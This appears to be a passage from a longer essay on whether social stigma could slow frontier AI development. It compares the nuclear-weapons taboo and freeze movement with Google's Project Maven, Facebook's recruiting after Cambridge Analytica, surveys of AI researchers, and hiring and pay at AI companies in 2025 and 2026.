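A taboo that covers only use would not be enough for AI. Barring accidents, a warhead does nothing until someone launches it, but a superintelligence might escape while its makers were still testing it. Miller and Elmore therefore need a stigma on building, the kind that failed in the nuclear case.

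### The prohibition treaty

Campaigners have tried since the 2010s to extend the stigma to owning the weapons. In a pledge that Austria launched in 2014, more than 100 governments promised to work to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It bans members from developing, making, owning, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, or helping anyone else do so.

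By 2026, 101 of the world's 197 states had signed or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has done so. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) lists Kyrgyzstan and Ghana among the recent supporters. Both already belonged to regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by joining, much as most biologists gave up little when they renounced human cloning.

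The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on November 30, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the remaining countries to ratify and warned that nuclear risks were rising, as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports. The members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating an international fund to pay for this help, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

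Supporters can reply that the treaty is young and that its members can pressure nuclear-armed countries without their consent. But in nearly six years the treaty has not led any nuclear-armed country to disarm. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

### Banks and bomb makers

Private companies make many of the missiles, submarines and other parts of a nuclear arsenal, so campaigners have also tried to cut off these companies' financing. The Dutch peace group PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons regularly publish *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a list of the companies' investors and lenders. They argue that financing a producer counts as helping it, which the prohibition treaty forbids.

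In 2021 the list named 338 financial institutions, which had made about $685 billion available in loans, underwriting, shares and bonds. The number fell to 287 in the 2024 edition and 260 in the 2025 edition. Some of those that left had publicly decided to, such as the large Dutch pension fund ABP, which announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in nuclear weapons producers.

Although the number of institutions has fallen, the total financing in the 2024 edition was about $820 billion, some 20% more than in 2021. Higher share prices account for part of the increase. The total also overstates how much goes to weapons, because it counts all the financing of companies such as Boeing that also make airliners. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several European asset managers have relaxed their rules against weapons companies, arguing that defending Europe is ethical.

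In the standard models, divestment barely raised oil companies' cost of capital. Bomb makers are even less exposed to it, because their customer is a government that wants the weapons and can pay whatever they cost. AI companies depend much more on private investors, but they could end up in a similar position if governments came to see their models as essential to national defense.

### How weapons scientists lived with the work

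The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson wanted to know how people could design nuclear weapons with a clear conscience. He had campaigned in San Francisco against the weapons, and in the late 1980s he moved to Livermore, the California town whose national laboratory designs American warheads. He interviewed the laboratory's scientists, went to their churches and spent time with their families, and described what he found in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

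In June 1982, police arrested more than 1,000 people who were trying to block the laboratory's gates. Gusterson found that many of the laboratory's scientists were liberals and that some had opposed the Vietnam War. Many had come for the equipment, the freedom to do interesting physics and a secure job, and had thought little about the ethics of the work before they joined.

Once there, they came to share the belief that nuclear weapons prevent war by making it too terrible to start, so that a well-designed warhead is one nobody will ever fire. Some considered designing them more ethical than designing conventional weapons, which armies actually use. The taboo on use therefore made the work easier to justify.

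Daily life at the laboratory strengthened these beliefs. Scientists could not discuss classified work with their husbands or wives, so only their colleagues fully understood what they did. Nuclear tests in the Nevada desert served as a kind of initiation, and a successful test raised a designer's standing.

A general theory of stigmatized jobs predicts much of this. Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner, two management scholars, set it out in the 1999 article *"How Can You Do It?"*, borrowing the sociologist Everett Hughes's term "dirty work" for jobs that others find physically, socially or morally tainted. Studies of many occupations had found that people in such jobs mostly don't think badly of themselves, though common sense suggests they would. Ashforth and Kreiner argued that disapproval pushes workers together, and that the group then gives them reasons to be proud.

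They described several ways groups do this. Workers can give the job a nobler purpose, as the Livermore scientists did with deterrence, or concentrate on parts of it that carry no stigma, such as the physics. They can also dismiss their critics as ignorant, or compare themselves with people whose work seems worse, as the scientists who looked down on conventional weapons did.

If the theory is right, condemning AI researchers could make them more loyal to their companies and to each other. Many already say they are building AI for a nobler purpose, such as curing diseases or making sure AI is safe. They also have high status, which Ashforth and Kreiner thought protects people in morally doubtful work, such as lawyers who defend criminals.

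This evidence has a large gap, though. Gusterson mostly met people who had taken the job and stayed, so he could not count the physicists who never applied. Ashforth and Kreiner built their theory on other people's studies and did not measure how many workers quit. A student choosing a first job does not yet have coworkers to supply excuses. Stigma could therefore discourage applicants even if it hardens current employees' resolve, and campaigners would do better to start at universities than at companies.

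### The nuclear freeze

The largest American campaign against nuclear weapons production paid little attention to the people who made the weapons. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Earlier campaigns had opposed individual weapons with technical arguments or asked only one side to give something up. Forsberg thought a simple demand on both sides would be far more popular.

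Lovely (2026) describes in *Freeze AI!* how quickly the nuclear freeze movement spread. In November 1980, 59% of voters in three districts of western Massachusetts backed a freeze, although Ronald Reagan carried the same districts in the presidential election. Similar measures passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot, in votes that covered about a third of the American electorate. On June 12, 1982, an estimated 1 million people marched to Central Park in New York, in what was then the largest protest in the country's history. Retired admirals, labor unions and Catholic bishops supported the movement.

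Lovely proposes the nuclear freeze movement as a model for stopping the race to replace people with machines, because it turned an expert debate into a question that ordinary voters could answer. Other campaigners have adopted the word "freeze", including the organizers of a national walkout in October 2026 to "Freeze AI".

The freeze never happened, and the United States and the Soviet Union both kept building weapons. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution in favor of a negotiated freeze, then voted the same month to fund the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze.

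Supporters argue that the movement changed policy anyway. Reagan entered office as a critic of arms control, but his administration opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, the month of the great march. Congress later limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted. By 1984 he was speaking much more warmly about peace, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the antinuclear movement much of the credit. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes the narrower claim that public pressure helped bring the administration to the negotiating table.

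Opponents of the freeze credit Reagan's military buildup and Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and badly needed to cut military spending. They say a freeze would have locked in Soviet advantages and removed any reason for Moscow to bargain. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, mocks AI campaigners for taking the movement as their model and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

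The timing supports Knopf's claim better than Wittner's. The talks began while the movement was at its height, but the large cuts came only after the Soviet leadership had changed, when the American movement was fading. American campaigners could push their own president to negotiate, but they had no comparable way to press the Soviet government, which did not tolerate independent peace groups. They needed a Soviet leader like Gorbachev before production slowed.

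## Google and Facebook: software engineers and employer scandals

The weapons scientists Gusterson studied knew what their laboratory made before they applied. Many engineers at Google and Facebook had joined companies that almost everyone admired, and then in 2018 both companies had embarrassing scandals. Frontier AI companies, including Google, recruit the same kind of people.

### Project Maven

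The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify people and objects in drone footage, because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google signed an 18-month contract that September. According to Fortune (2018), the contract was part of Google's push to sell cloud services to the government, a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. Google tried to keep its role quiet, but Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed it in March 2018.

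More than 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google cancel the contract and stay out of "the business of war". They made up almost 5% of the roughly 85,000 people at Google's parent company, Alphabet. At least a dozen employees resigned. The signers also warned that military surveillance work could "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", according to Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*. One person who resigned had realized that they could no longer recommend Google to anyone, according to Wccftech's *Google Goes Through First Known Mass Resignations*. Over 200 academics, including AI researchers, signed a separate letter against the project. The engineers therefore faced disapproval from colleagues and leading people in their field, whose opinions they had reason to value.

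On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not seek another Maven contract. Google would keep working on the project until March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not ruled out other military AI contracts. A week later, Google published AI principles in which it said it would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, though it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

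Google's managers may have feared that many more people would leave or turn down offers, since a dozen resignations alone could not have hurt a company of that size. They also had little to lose by giving in. Leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff expected Maven and related work to bring in $15 million at first and eventually $250 million a year, or about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. And some of the objectors were hard to replace. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for sensitive military work.

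A frontier AI company would lose far more by giving up frontier training, so its managers would probably resist much harder than Google's did.

Maven continued without Google. Other large technology companies had also wanted the contract, according to The Intercept (2019). Palantir, a data company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies, had reportedly taken over Google's part by the end of 2019. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a $480 million contract for Maven software, and a year later raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

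Google did give up more than Maven. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Google also lacked some of the security certifications it needed, so the principles may have cost it less than this suggests. Some Microsoft employees asked their company to drop out as well. Microsoft refused and won the contract in October 2019, as Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) recount in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*

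### What became of the pledge

Google returned to military work in stages. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each won a share of JEDI's successor, a cloud program worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, six years and eight months after making it.

In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and it kept the deal although about 1,000 employees signed a letter against it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The signers were about half a percent of Alphabet's employees, down from almost 5% for an earlier protest letter, and the workforce had more than doubled between the two.

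A former engineer who resigned over Maven gave Nolan two reasons why staff had lost influence. Layoffs across the industry had made people more worried about their jobs, and Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees had used to organize. If that is right, the 2018 protesters succeeded partly because engineers were scarce and could easily find one another, and neither condition depends on how strongly people disapprove of the work.

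### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

Google's staff objected to one project, whereas Facebook's scandal concerned its main business, which depends on collecting personal data. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

In May 2019 CNBC reported that candidates had become much more likely to turn Facebook down. According to the text Slashdot quotes, CNBC's sources were more than half a dozen recruiters who had recently left the company. They said that 85% of new graduates from top universities accepted Facebook's full-time offers in the 2017–18 school year, but only 35 to 55% had done so as of December 2018. TheWrap's *Facebook Struggles to Recruit Top Talent After Scandal-Filled Year* adds that Carnegie Mellon, which has one of the country's best computer science departments,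 had the lowest rate. Among software engineers for product teams, acceptance fell from about 90% in late 2016 to about 50% in early 2019. Gizmodo reports that one former university recruiter blamed the privacy scandals for students' loss of interest.

A Facebook spokesperson told Business Insider that "these numbers are totally wrong", but did not immediately say what was wrong with them. CNBC's reporter stood by the story. Former recruiters may see only part of a company's hiring, and some may have left unhappy, but the company could have settled the matter by publishing its own figures.

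Even if the numbers are right, the scandal may explain only part of the fall. The series for engineers begins more than a year before the Cambridge Analytica story, and in between Facebook faced an uproar over Russian propaganda in the 2016 election. Money probably mattered too, since Facebook pays engineers partly in shares, and its share price fell 19% in a day in July 2018 after it warned that growth would slow. The figure for graduates compares a full school year with the first months of the next one, and students who decide early may differ from those who wait until spring.

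Lower acceptance rates create a lot of extra work for recruiters. A company that wants 100 graduates has to make about 118 offers if 85% accept, but about 222 if only 45% do. At the lower rate, it also has to go further down its list of applicants, as in the tobacco example.

But Facebook still grew very fast.

| End of year | Facebook (later Meta) employees | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 25,105 | |
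| 2018 | 35,587 | +42% |
| 2019 | 44,942 | +26% |
| 2020 | 58,604 | +30% |
| 2021 | 71,970 | +23% |
| 2022 | 86,482 | +20% |
| 2023 | 67,317 | −22% |

Facebook's workforce grew by more than 40% in the year of the scandal. The company hired some of the new staff to review posts and improve security, in response to the criticism. Its workforce shrank in 2023 because of layoffs, after it had expanded too quickly during the pandemic and its advertising revenue had slipped. It dismissed about 21,000 people in two rounds, so it was not desperate for staff.

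There is no clear sign that Facebook paid a premium either. Its median employee earned about $240,000 in 2017, $229,000 in 2018 and $248,000 in 2019. Facebook may still have paid some engineers extra to overlook the scandal, since median pay depends on the mix of jobs and may not reflect generous offers to a few candidates.

The scandal seems to have lowered employees' opinion of Facebook. The company topped Glassdoor's list of the best places to work in the United States for 2018, which is based on employee reviews. It fell to 7th for 2019 and 23rd for 2020, then recovered to 11th for 2021. Facebook has not published its job-offer acceptance rates, so outsiders can't tell when candidates came back, but any shortage was too mild or too brief to stop the company from growing.

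Graduates' reluctance to work at Facebook also didn't make it abandon its business model. The largest change in how the company handled data came from the Federal Trade Commission, which fined it $5 billion in July 2019 and ordered it to set up a stricter privacy program.

### Experiments with employers' reputations

Too much was happening at once at both companies to isolate the effect of a bad reputation. Experimenters can isolate it by advertising the same job to everyone and changing only what applicants learn about the employer.

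Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real data-entry company and advertised for workers. More than 1,100 people responded. The researchers varied the wage they offered, and told only some people about the company's work for good causes. Those who heard about it were 25% more likely to apply, about the same effect as raising the wage by 36%. Telling people about this work also attracted workers who were more productive and made fewer mistakes.

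In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) measured how much pay people would give up. She recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short online tasks, in the name of an invented company. Most participants read that the company gave money to charity, while the rest read nothing about donations. Everyone then stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. The computer drew a payment at random, and only people who had said they would accept that amount got the work, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

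In the final sample of 434 people, those who had read nothing about charity asked for 15.8 cents on average, and those who had read about it asked for 14.0 cents, or 11% less. The difference was only marginally significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. The effect was much larger among workers whose past employers had approved all their work. These workers asked for about 7 cents more than other workers when they hadn't seen the charity message, but about 6 cents less than that when they had.

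Burbano also worked with a real start-up that advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a website for freelancers. Half of the applicants read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the others. But only 79 people took part, and a few very high bids widened the gap. When she left out the most extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the applicants, the gap shrank to about $30. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, which may have affected bids too. Better-qualified freelancers did not respond to the message significantly more than others.

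The Mechanical Turk results and those of Hedblom and colleagues both suggest that the best workers care most about an employer's morals. If so, stigma could drive away the people AI companies most need. But in Burbano's surveys, the workers who asked for less pay were those who took the charity program as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly, so their motive may have been self-interest. Online workers have reason to worry about fair treatment, since an anonymous employer might refuse to pay them. An engineer with an offer from Google or OpenAI has a contract and can ask friends what the company is like, and so has less need to rely on its reputation.

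These experiments also compare a virtuous employer with an ordinary one, whereas stigma would make an ordinary employer look immoral, and people may respond more strongly to that. In Burbano's later experiment, *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (2021), online workers were told their employer's position on a divisive political issue. Those who disagreed with it became less motivated, but those who agreed did not become measurably more motivated. If disapproval of an AI company works the same way, the charity experiments understate its effect.

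None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether people get used to a disreputable employer, and someone who gives up 2 cents for a principle may not give up $200,000 a year. The wage gaps that Schneider and colleagues measured in ordinary jobs in Swiss industries are a better guide to the size of a lasting premium.

### What AI researchers said they would refuse

Maven prompted several surveys of people who worked in AI. All of them predate ChatGPT, so they describe researchers' opinions before the present boom.

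*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, conducted in September and October 2019, of 524 researchers who had published at one of the two leading machine learning conferences. Among respondents, 59% supported Google's decision to leave Maven and 9% opposed it. Opinions on other military work depended heavily on what the AI would do. For example, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics.

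Zhang and colleagues then asked those who opposed each kind of work what they would do if their own organization took it on. For lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of the whole sample said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Even if only a tenth of the 31% left, the loss would be noticeable at a research laboratory.

At Google, though, the dozen or so who resigned were about 0.3% of those who signed the letter, and a far smaller fraction of the company. The comparison is not quite fair, because most Google employees are not AI researchers, Maven analyzed video and did not fire at anyone, and Google gave in before most objectors had to decide whether to resign. Still, saying in a survey that you would threaten to resign carries no risk. Only 17% of the researchers who received the survey answered it, and those who did were more likely to work at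 universities, where a company's military contracts don't affect their jobs.

People in industry were more relaxed. In spring 2020, Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies. Of these, 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. Their main reason for taking such work was the interesting research problems, much as it had been for many of the Livermore scientists.

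The survey also included an experiment in which each person read about one imaginary Pentagon contract. Among those asked about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to do the work, compared with only 42% of those asked about building augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Few said they would resign if their employer bid for the contract, and objectors more often said they would avoid the project or raise concerns with a manager. Only 19 to 27 people read each version, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between disaster relief and combat is large enough to take seriously.

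Many respondents also had little idea who was paying for their work, and only 17% of those who answered the question said they always knew who funded a project. Stigmatizing a customer can't deter engineers who don't know they are working for it.

Between December 2020 and April 2021, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, surveyed 1,178 people, including engineers in Silicon Valley and at defense contractors, as well as computer science graduates. About a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). Georgetown's CSET later compared the RAND survey with its own and concluded that most people in both were comfortable with Pentagon work. However, only 4% of the people Aiken and colleagues contacted for the Georgetown survey replied, and people who despise the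 military may have been the least likely to answer.

In all of these surveys, people objected to particular uses of AI much more than to an employer or to AI research itself. The researchers Zhang surveyed in 2019 trusted OpenAI, DeepMind and Google more than most other technology companies, and Facebook was the American company they trusted least. An engineer at a company with many products could avoid military work by changing teams, but that is harder when the product is one general model. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that improvements made for other purposes could now end up harming people. General models could therefore make stigma harder for engineers to escape, but only if the engineers feel responsible for everything their model does.

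### How far the Maven norm spread

For a few years after Maven, other AI companies also kept some distance from the military. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. That November, Meta allowed American defense agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, whose license had barred military use.

By May 2026, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology in classified systems on broadly similar terms, according to Nolan. Anthropic alone refused to allow its technology to be used for "any lawful purpose". The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. A company that refused the Pentagon now risked losing other customers too, whereas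 in 2018 Google could please its staff by giving up a small contract.

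## Hiring at frontier AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Facebook kept growing while graduates were reportedly turning down its job offers, so a company can have trouble recruiting even as its headcount rises. The share of job offers that candidates accept would be better evidence, but frontier AI companies do not publish it. Outsiders have to judge from how fast the companies grow, how many people leave and where those people go.

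Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 late that year, when OpenAI had 770, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by September 30, 2026, almost eighteen times as many as in late 2023.

The best recent figures on researchers come from Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) published them in August. The older retention figures in the last column come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, as reported in two articles, Fortune (2025) and Fortune (2025).

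| Company | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Hires per departure | Retention, 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| Meta | – | 3 (2025) | 64% |

All four companies were hiring more of these people than they lost. But Anthropic's 80% is the share of a small group, those hired between 2021 and early 2023, who were still there two years later (Jackson, 2025, *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*). Most current employees joined long after that. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* that the median employee has been there about nine months, which is plausible because a workforce growing 152% a year doubles in nine months. About half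 of Anthropic's employees therefore joined in 2026, despite any disapproval they expected.

SignalFire has also published much lower figures for hires per departure. For engineers in 2025, OODA Loop reports them as 2.68 at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. The ranking is the same as Zeki's, but the Anthropic figure is hard to believe. A company that grew 152% in a year while hiring 2.68 people per departure would lose about 90 people for every 100 it started with. At Zeki's ratio of 22, it would lose about 7, which fits much better with the retention figure.

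Google DeepMind has had the most trouble hiring and keeping staff. It hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and now hires about 2. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Zeki also pointed to tighter rules on publishing research. None of these reasons is moral disapproval of building AI, and some of the frustration was that Google was not building it faster.

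Of those who left DeepMind in the year before the report, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. An unusually large number left to start their own companies. But these figures, like Gusterson's interviews at Livermore, leave out people who never applied.

### What the companies pay

In 2017, the best-paid AI researchers earned as much as $500,000 a year, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. By around 2023, pay packages for top software engineers had passed $700,000. In 2025, Meta began building a team to catch up with its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted.

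Calcalist reported offers of up to $300 million over four years to senior engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta hired 11 engineers from these companies. Google DeepMind offered some researchers $20 million a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions*. OpenAI responded with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees take ownership of their shares sooner.

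Ordinary employees have done well too. Anthropic's staff cost it over $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). When the company went public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). A few very large holdings raise that average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held over $10 million, so the typical stake was probably closer to $10 million.

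Most of the largest offers came from frontier AI companies bidding against each other, so these sums are not evidence of a pay premium for disreputable work. A researcher who turns down Meta to stay at OpenAI still works at a frontier AI company and does not avoid any stigma by staying. Measuring a premium would require finding out what pay the same researcher would accept for similar work at a respectable employer, much as Frank did with the Cornell seniors.

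Researchers in the 2025 contest did care about a company's reputation, but mostly its reputation for being good at AI. Some people Meta courted hesitated because of its "laggard history in generative AI", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some leaders thought culture and good colleagues mattered more than most people had expected, even against such large offers. So researchers do turn down money for other reasons, as the theory of stigma requires.

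The companies could easily afford a premium if they had to pay one. At $100,000 a month each, Anthropic's 5,300 employees cost about $6.4 billion a year. Schneider and colleagues found that Swiss wages rose by at most 15% for each standard deviation of perceived immorality. An extra 15% would cost Anthropic about $1 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or roughly $1 billion every five days.

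### What students and mathematicians object to

In spring 2026, graduates of the University of Central Florida booed Gloria Caulfield, a real estate developer, when she told them that AI was "the next Industrial Revolution". At least 25 graduating classes heard speeches about AI that season, according to *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs* (Schlott, 2026). Audiences booed some speakers who praised AI and cheered some who attacked it. At Harvard, the comedian Ronny Chieng drew loud applause for telling students that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI", according to *Ronny Chieng says what everyone's thinking about AI at Harvard* (General, 2026).

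Students had several grievances. University of Arizona students booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, when he praised AI, but University Herald's *University of Arizona Students Boo Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026) reports that some had already been protesting over his record. Stanford graduates chanted "free, free Palestine" as they walked out on Google's current chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The College Fix's *Pro-Palestinian Stanford grads storm out of stadium amid Google CEO commencement speech* (2026). That protest belongs with the objections to Google's government contracts and is little evidence of opposition to AI itself.

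Schlott links the mood to students' anxiety about finding work. Miller expected unemployment to set off the backlash, so the booing fits his forecast quite well. But the same students might still accept a job at OpenAI. Someone who resents AI for making entry-level jobs scarce has fewer alternatives and may be less able to turn down a good offer on principle. General notes that Silicon Valley companies still recruit heavily at Harvard. Only a handful of people in a stadium full of graduates could get a research job at a frontier AI company, so the booing is weak evidence of what those few think.

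Student columnist Amelia Zai came closer to the concerns of Miller and Elmore. In the Daily Bruin's *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), she cited warnings of human extinction, including those of a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that September, and blamed human greed for the race between companies. She urged UCLA's laboratories to weigh the harm their work with AI companies could do, but did not ask them to end the partnerships. Most of the partners she named, such as Broadcom and Coco Robotics, do not train frontier models. William Chang, a doctoral student she interviewed, doubted that superintelligence was near and made the usual replaceability argument: "If OpenAI isn't developing the new insane chatbot, somebody else will."

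Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks for their models. They argued that mathematicians want understanding, that a solution is only a proxy for it, and that the race to collect solutions harms the field.

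AI companies could satisfy the medalists by choosing problems differently and explaining the solutions better, while training the same models. Still, the companies recruit mathematicians, and their engineers may find disapproval from Terence Tao harder to ignore than a booing crowd. Google's staff faced similar disapproval from leading academics over Project Maven. Some prominent academics still join AI companies, however. In 2026 Jelani Nelson, who chaired Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science division, took leave to join Anthropic, according to The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate, an OpenAI Co-Founder*.

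### Moving to a company with a better name

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the company's reputation to put pressure on its rivals. In a blog post of November 30, 2026, he wrote that many recruits had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Fore reports his claim that this has often led rivals to look more closely at Anthropic's policies. At a 2024 conference, he described a rival getting "really sick of it" after five such messages and setting up a team to do the same thing.

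If this account is right, a bad reputation can change how a company behaves without making anyone leave the industry. But the account is Amodei's own, and the method he describes also helps him recruit. He also does not want the pressure to stop AI development, and in the same post he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic has drawn staff from its rivals. In SignalFire's 2025 report, OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. In 2026 Anthropic hired co-founders of OpenAI and xAI and the president of Microsoft's AI platform (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). But Anthropic also offered shares that were rising fast, so ethics cannot explain all of these moves. And in 2025 Daniel Gross gave up running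 Safe Superintelligence, a startup named for its focus on safety, to join Meta.

A company seen as the responsible one can gain from stigma on the others, and this can cancel the effect on the industry as a whole. Suppose four companies each want to hire 100 people from a pool of 600, and half of the pool refuses to work anywhere disreputable. If all four companies are disreputable, only 300 people are willing, and 100 jobs stay empty. If one company is exempt, it can choose from the whole pool and fill all its jobs with people who refuse the other three. The other three can then fill their 300 jobs with the 300 people who don't mind.

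This helps explain why Miller and Elmore condemn Anthropic's employees as firmly as those of other AI companies. In their view, a respectable frontier AI company gives people with a conscience a way to keep building the technology. Someone who thinks careful companies make the outcome safer would want to stigmatize only the careless ones. The two groups could therefore work against each other even if they agreed about every other company.

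Anthropic tries to screen out people who come only for the money. It told SignalFire that it was comfortable turning away even top candidates who don't share its mission (*What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*). Every applicant goes through a culture interview. One recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had honestly said they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

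The question is easy to prepare for. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Aline Lerner, who runs an interview preparation company, considers this sensible when the job could raise their salary by $200,000. A source told Mills that Amodei wonders whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. So a good reputation may attract conscientious people at first, but the success it helps bring also attracts people who have only learned what to say.

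The same reputation can help attract customers. When Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, it lost government contracts, but its Claude app soon reached first place in the US app store rankings.

### Researchers who are hard to replace

Nolan writes that fairly few people have the experience to train and improve frontier models. If campaigners could persuade a few hundred of them to stop, that might slow development more than deterring thousands of graduates would. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) explains that research depends on trust and on knowledge that teams build over years, so departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay.

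Meta may be an example. By August 2025, only 3 of the 14 researchers who wrote its 2023 paper introducing the Llama model still worked there, according to Jackson, and Meta had fallen behind its rivals. The departures may have contributed to this, or people may have left because the work was going badly. Either way, the talent Meta lost stayed in AI. Two of the researchers had founded Mistral AI, a French company that now competes with Meta.

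The same thing has happened at Google. Thirteen of the 29 researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, have left DeepMind. David Silver, who led DeepMind's best-known work on game-playing systems, left after nearly 13 years and raised $1.1 billion for a startup. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to start Discovery Loop. Moves like these can slow one company while adding another developer. Stigma would have to lead such people to give up this kind of research altogether, even when investors offer them large sums to continue it.

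The people who are hardest to replace are probably also the hardest to shame out of the field, because they have the best offers and the most status among their colleagues. Researchers told Axios they also cared about influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Leaving means giving up a great deal for someone who believes AI is about to reshape the world and has a say in how.

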